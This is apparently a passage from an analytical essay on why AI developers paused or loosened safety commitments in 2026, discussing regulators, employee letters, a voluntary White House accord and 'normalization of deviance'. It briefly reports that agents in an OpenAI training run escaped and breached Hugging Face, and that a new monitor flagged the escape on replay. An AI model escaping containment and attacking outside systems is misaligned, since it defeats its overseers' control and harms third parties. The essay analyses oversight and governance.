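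Some of this pressure came from the government. An official at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating several AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so fear of regulators could have contributed even to the August pause. A Senate inquiry followed in September. But the administration was also promising not to slow AI down, and nobody is known to have ordered these pauses, whereas the government did order restrictions on Fable 5 in June. Government pressure probably made the companies more careful without determining when they paused.

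Employees also pressed for restraint in a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so developers have good reason to listen to them. But the letter appeared in the same summer as the incidents and investigations, so its effect is hard to isolate. If the letter mattered, companies where more employees signed should have held back more, even without a serious incident. The breach is enough to explain the timing of at least one halt, OpenAI's in September.

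Imitation explains the pauses poorly, because OpenAI's rivals kept releasing models during its halt instead of waiting too. Reuters reported that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the breach.

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Matching a promise is easy at first and keeps a rival from looking more responsible, so Altman may have been responding to competition for public trust rather than to uncertainty about what works.

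### What had happened by December

OpenAI had resumed training by early October. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, described GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company had held back. It also described a requirement for stronger evidence of a model's good behavior throughout training, which OpenAI expected to slow its releases.

OpenAI was by then monitoring all its frontier reinforcement-learning runs. When it replayed the July incident with the new system, the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the attack looked like when it ran the test.

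It is less clear how far either company had carried out its promise on embedded evaluators. METR and the British AI Security Institute tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its November release, but testing a nearly finished model is a much older practice. Embedded evaluators could also watch how a company trains its models and check whether it follows its own rules. A developer that wanted credit for the promise without its inconvenience could admit the evaluators but limit what they see or publish.

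Around the beginning of December, OpenAI called for shared limits on the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. One aim was to keep careful companies from suffering commercially. The proposal is close to Anthropic's 2023 pledge, but would apply to every leading developer. Both companies had come to argue that the strongest restraints need to be collective.

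### An agreement without enforcement

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit reported that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding".

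The accord can't have caused the summer's pauses, since it came after them. Its effects should appear later, and each mechanism would produce different ones. If companies are responding to legal penalties, they will do the cheap parts and neglect the rest. If they care about legitimacy, they will do whatever is visible, such as naming an auditor, even if the auditor can't change anything. If auditing becomes a professional norm, auditors will develop common standards and companies will find it awkward to refuse them.

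The Seoul pledge is the closest precedent for the accord. Eight of its twenty signatories fell short without penalty, but most of the others published a framework that no law then required. The accord calls for more than a published framework. It also has only six corporate signatories, so it is easier to see who has not complied. The president who sponsored it can reward or punish companies in other ways. Trump appointed Jay Clayton in October to head a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo, but an overseer has limited power to enforce an agreement that contains no penalties.

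The accord's effect will soon be harder to judge because Illinois will require annual independent audits from January 2028. A company that hires an auditor late in 2027 may be preparing for that law. Audits that begin much earlier, or that go beyond what Illinois requires, would be better evidence that the accord itself had an effect.

### Normalization of deviance

Safety standards can also slip inside a company without pressure from any particular rival. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" to describe what happened before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Engineers had seen damage to the rocket's O-ring seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe.

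In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers face the same danger, and they describe four mechanisms. Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle, and past success looks like proof of safety. Information about risks fails to pass between departments, and outside overseers become too close to the companies they oversee.

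Competition contributes to the first of these, so normalization is not entirely separate from the other explanations. But it differs from the race model, in which teams knowingly trade safety for a better chance of winning. Under normalization, people can follow every procedure and believe that their standards are as high as ever.

Barkett and colleagues propose a way to distinguish this drift from learning. If companies are learning, they would revise their policies in response to new safety information, and their thresholds would become more precise or stricter. If standards are drifting, revisions would follow competitive events, procedures would become more permissive, and provisions about rivals would become more entrenched.

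Anthropic's revisions give some support to both explanations. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between its regular tests from three months to six and dropped a fixed safety margin. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. In May 2025, the month it activated its third level of safeguards, it decided that this level need not protect against sophisticated insiders. It at first refused to use rivals as an excuse, but later addressed them in a footnote and then in an appendix, which was still in place in version 3.4 in July 2026.

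But Anthropic gave reasons for these changes that were unrelated to rivals. It found, for example, that testing every three months left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also added thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research and for AI that helps state weapons programs. Over time, the commitments became more permissive about pausing and more detailed about which capabilities to watch.

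Another weakness of the proposed test is that competitors release new models so often that almost any revision will come soon after a competitive event. The test also makes it hard to separate drift from a deliberate response to competition, since both predict looser rules after a rival's success. How a company presents the change may be more informative. Anthropic announced the end of its pledge and explained it at length, which looks like a deliberate decision. The smaller revisions, each reasonable enough by itself, are more likely examples of normalization.

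OpenAI's September halt also fits the theory badly, because the company stopped over a limited breach. The breaches in Anthropic's tests fit better, because the earliest happened about three months before the company disclosed them. The delay could reflect poor communication inside the company, although the breaches may just have taken time to find and investigate.

Barkett and colleagues accept that the public record is consistent with both drift and learning, and that the full evidence usually emerges only after a disaster. All their historical cases ended in disaster, so the cases can show how standards slip but not how often this leads to catastrophe. They suggest comparing policy revisions with the accounts of people who left AI companies, such as the former OpenAI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Jan Leike. These accounts could show whether staff noticed standards falling at the time,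 though people who resign over safety are unlikely to be typical employees.

### How much three years can show

One abandoned pledge is weak evidence of how long such pledges usually last. Anthropic's lasted two years and five months. Suppose a pledge has the same chance of ending every month. About 22% of pledges would end within that time if they lasted ten years on average, and about 70% would if they lasted two. The two-year average fits better, but a single case can't rule out the ten-year one.

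The record is more useful for rejecting strong claims about competition. Anthropic weakened its pledge while it was growing, so competition can weaken a norm without driving anyone out of business. Competition also doesn't make every voluntary pause impossible, since OpenAI stopped training its best models while its rivals released theirs.

Those pauses were short, however. OpenAI's lasted eleven days, and the company could expect to resume once it had fixed a known fault. Anthropic's original pledge could have required it to stop until adequate safeguards existed, perhaps for years. No leading developer has yet continued a pause while losing customers to its rivals.
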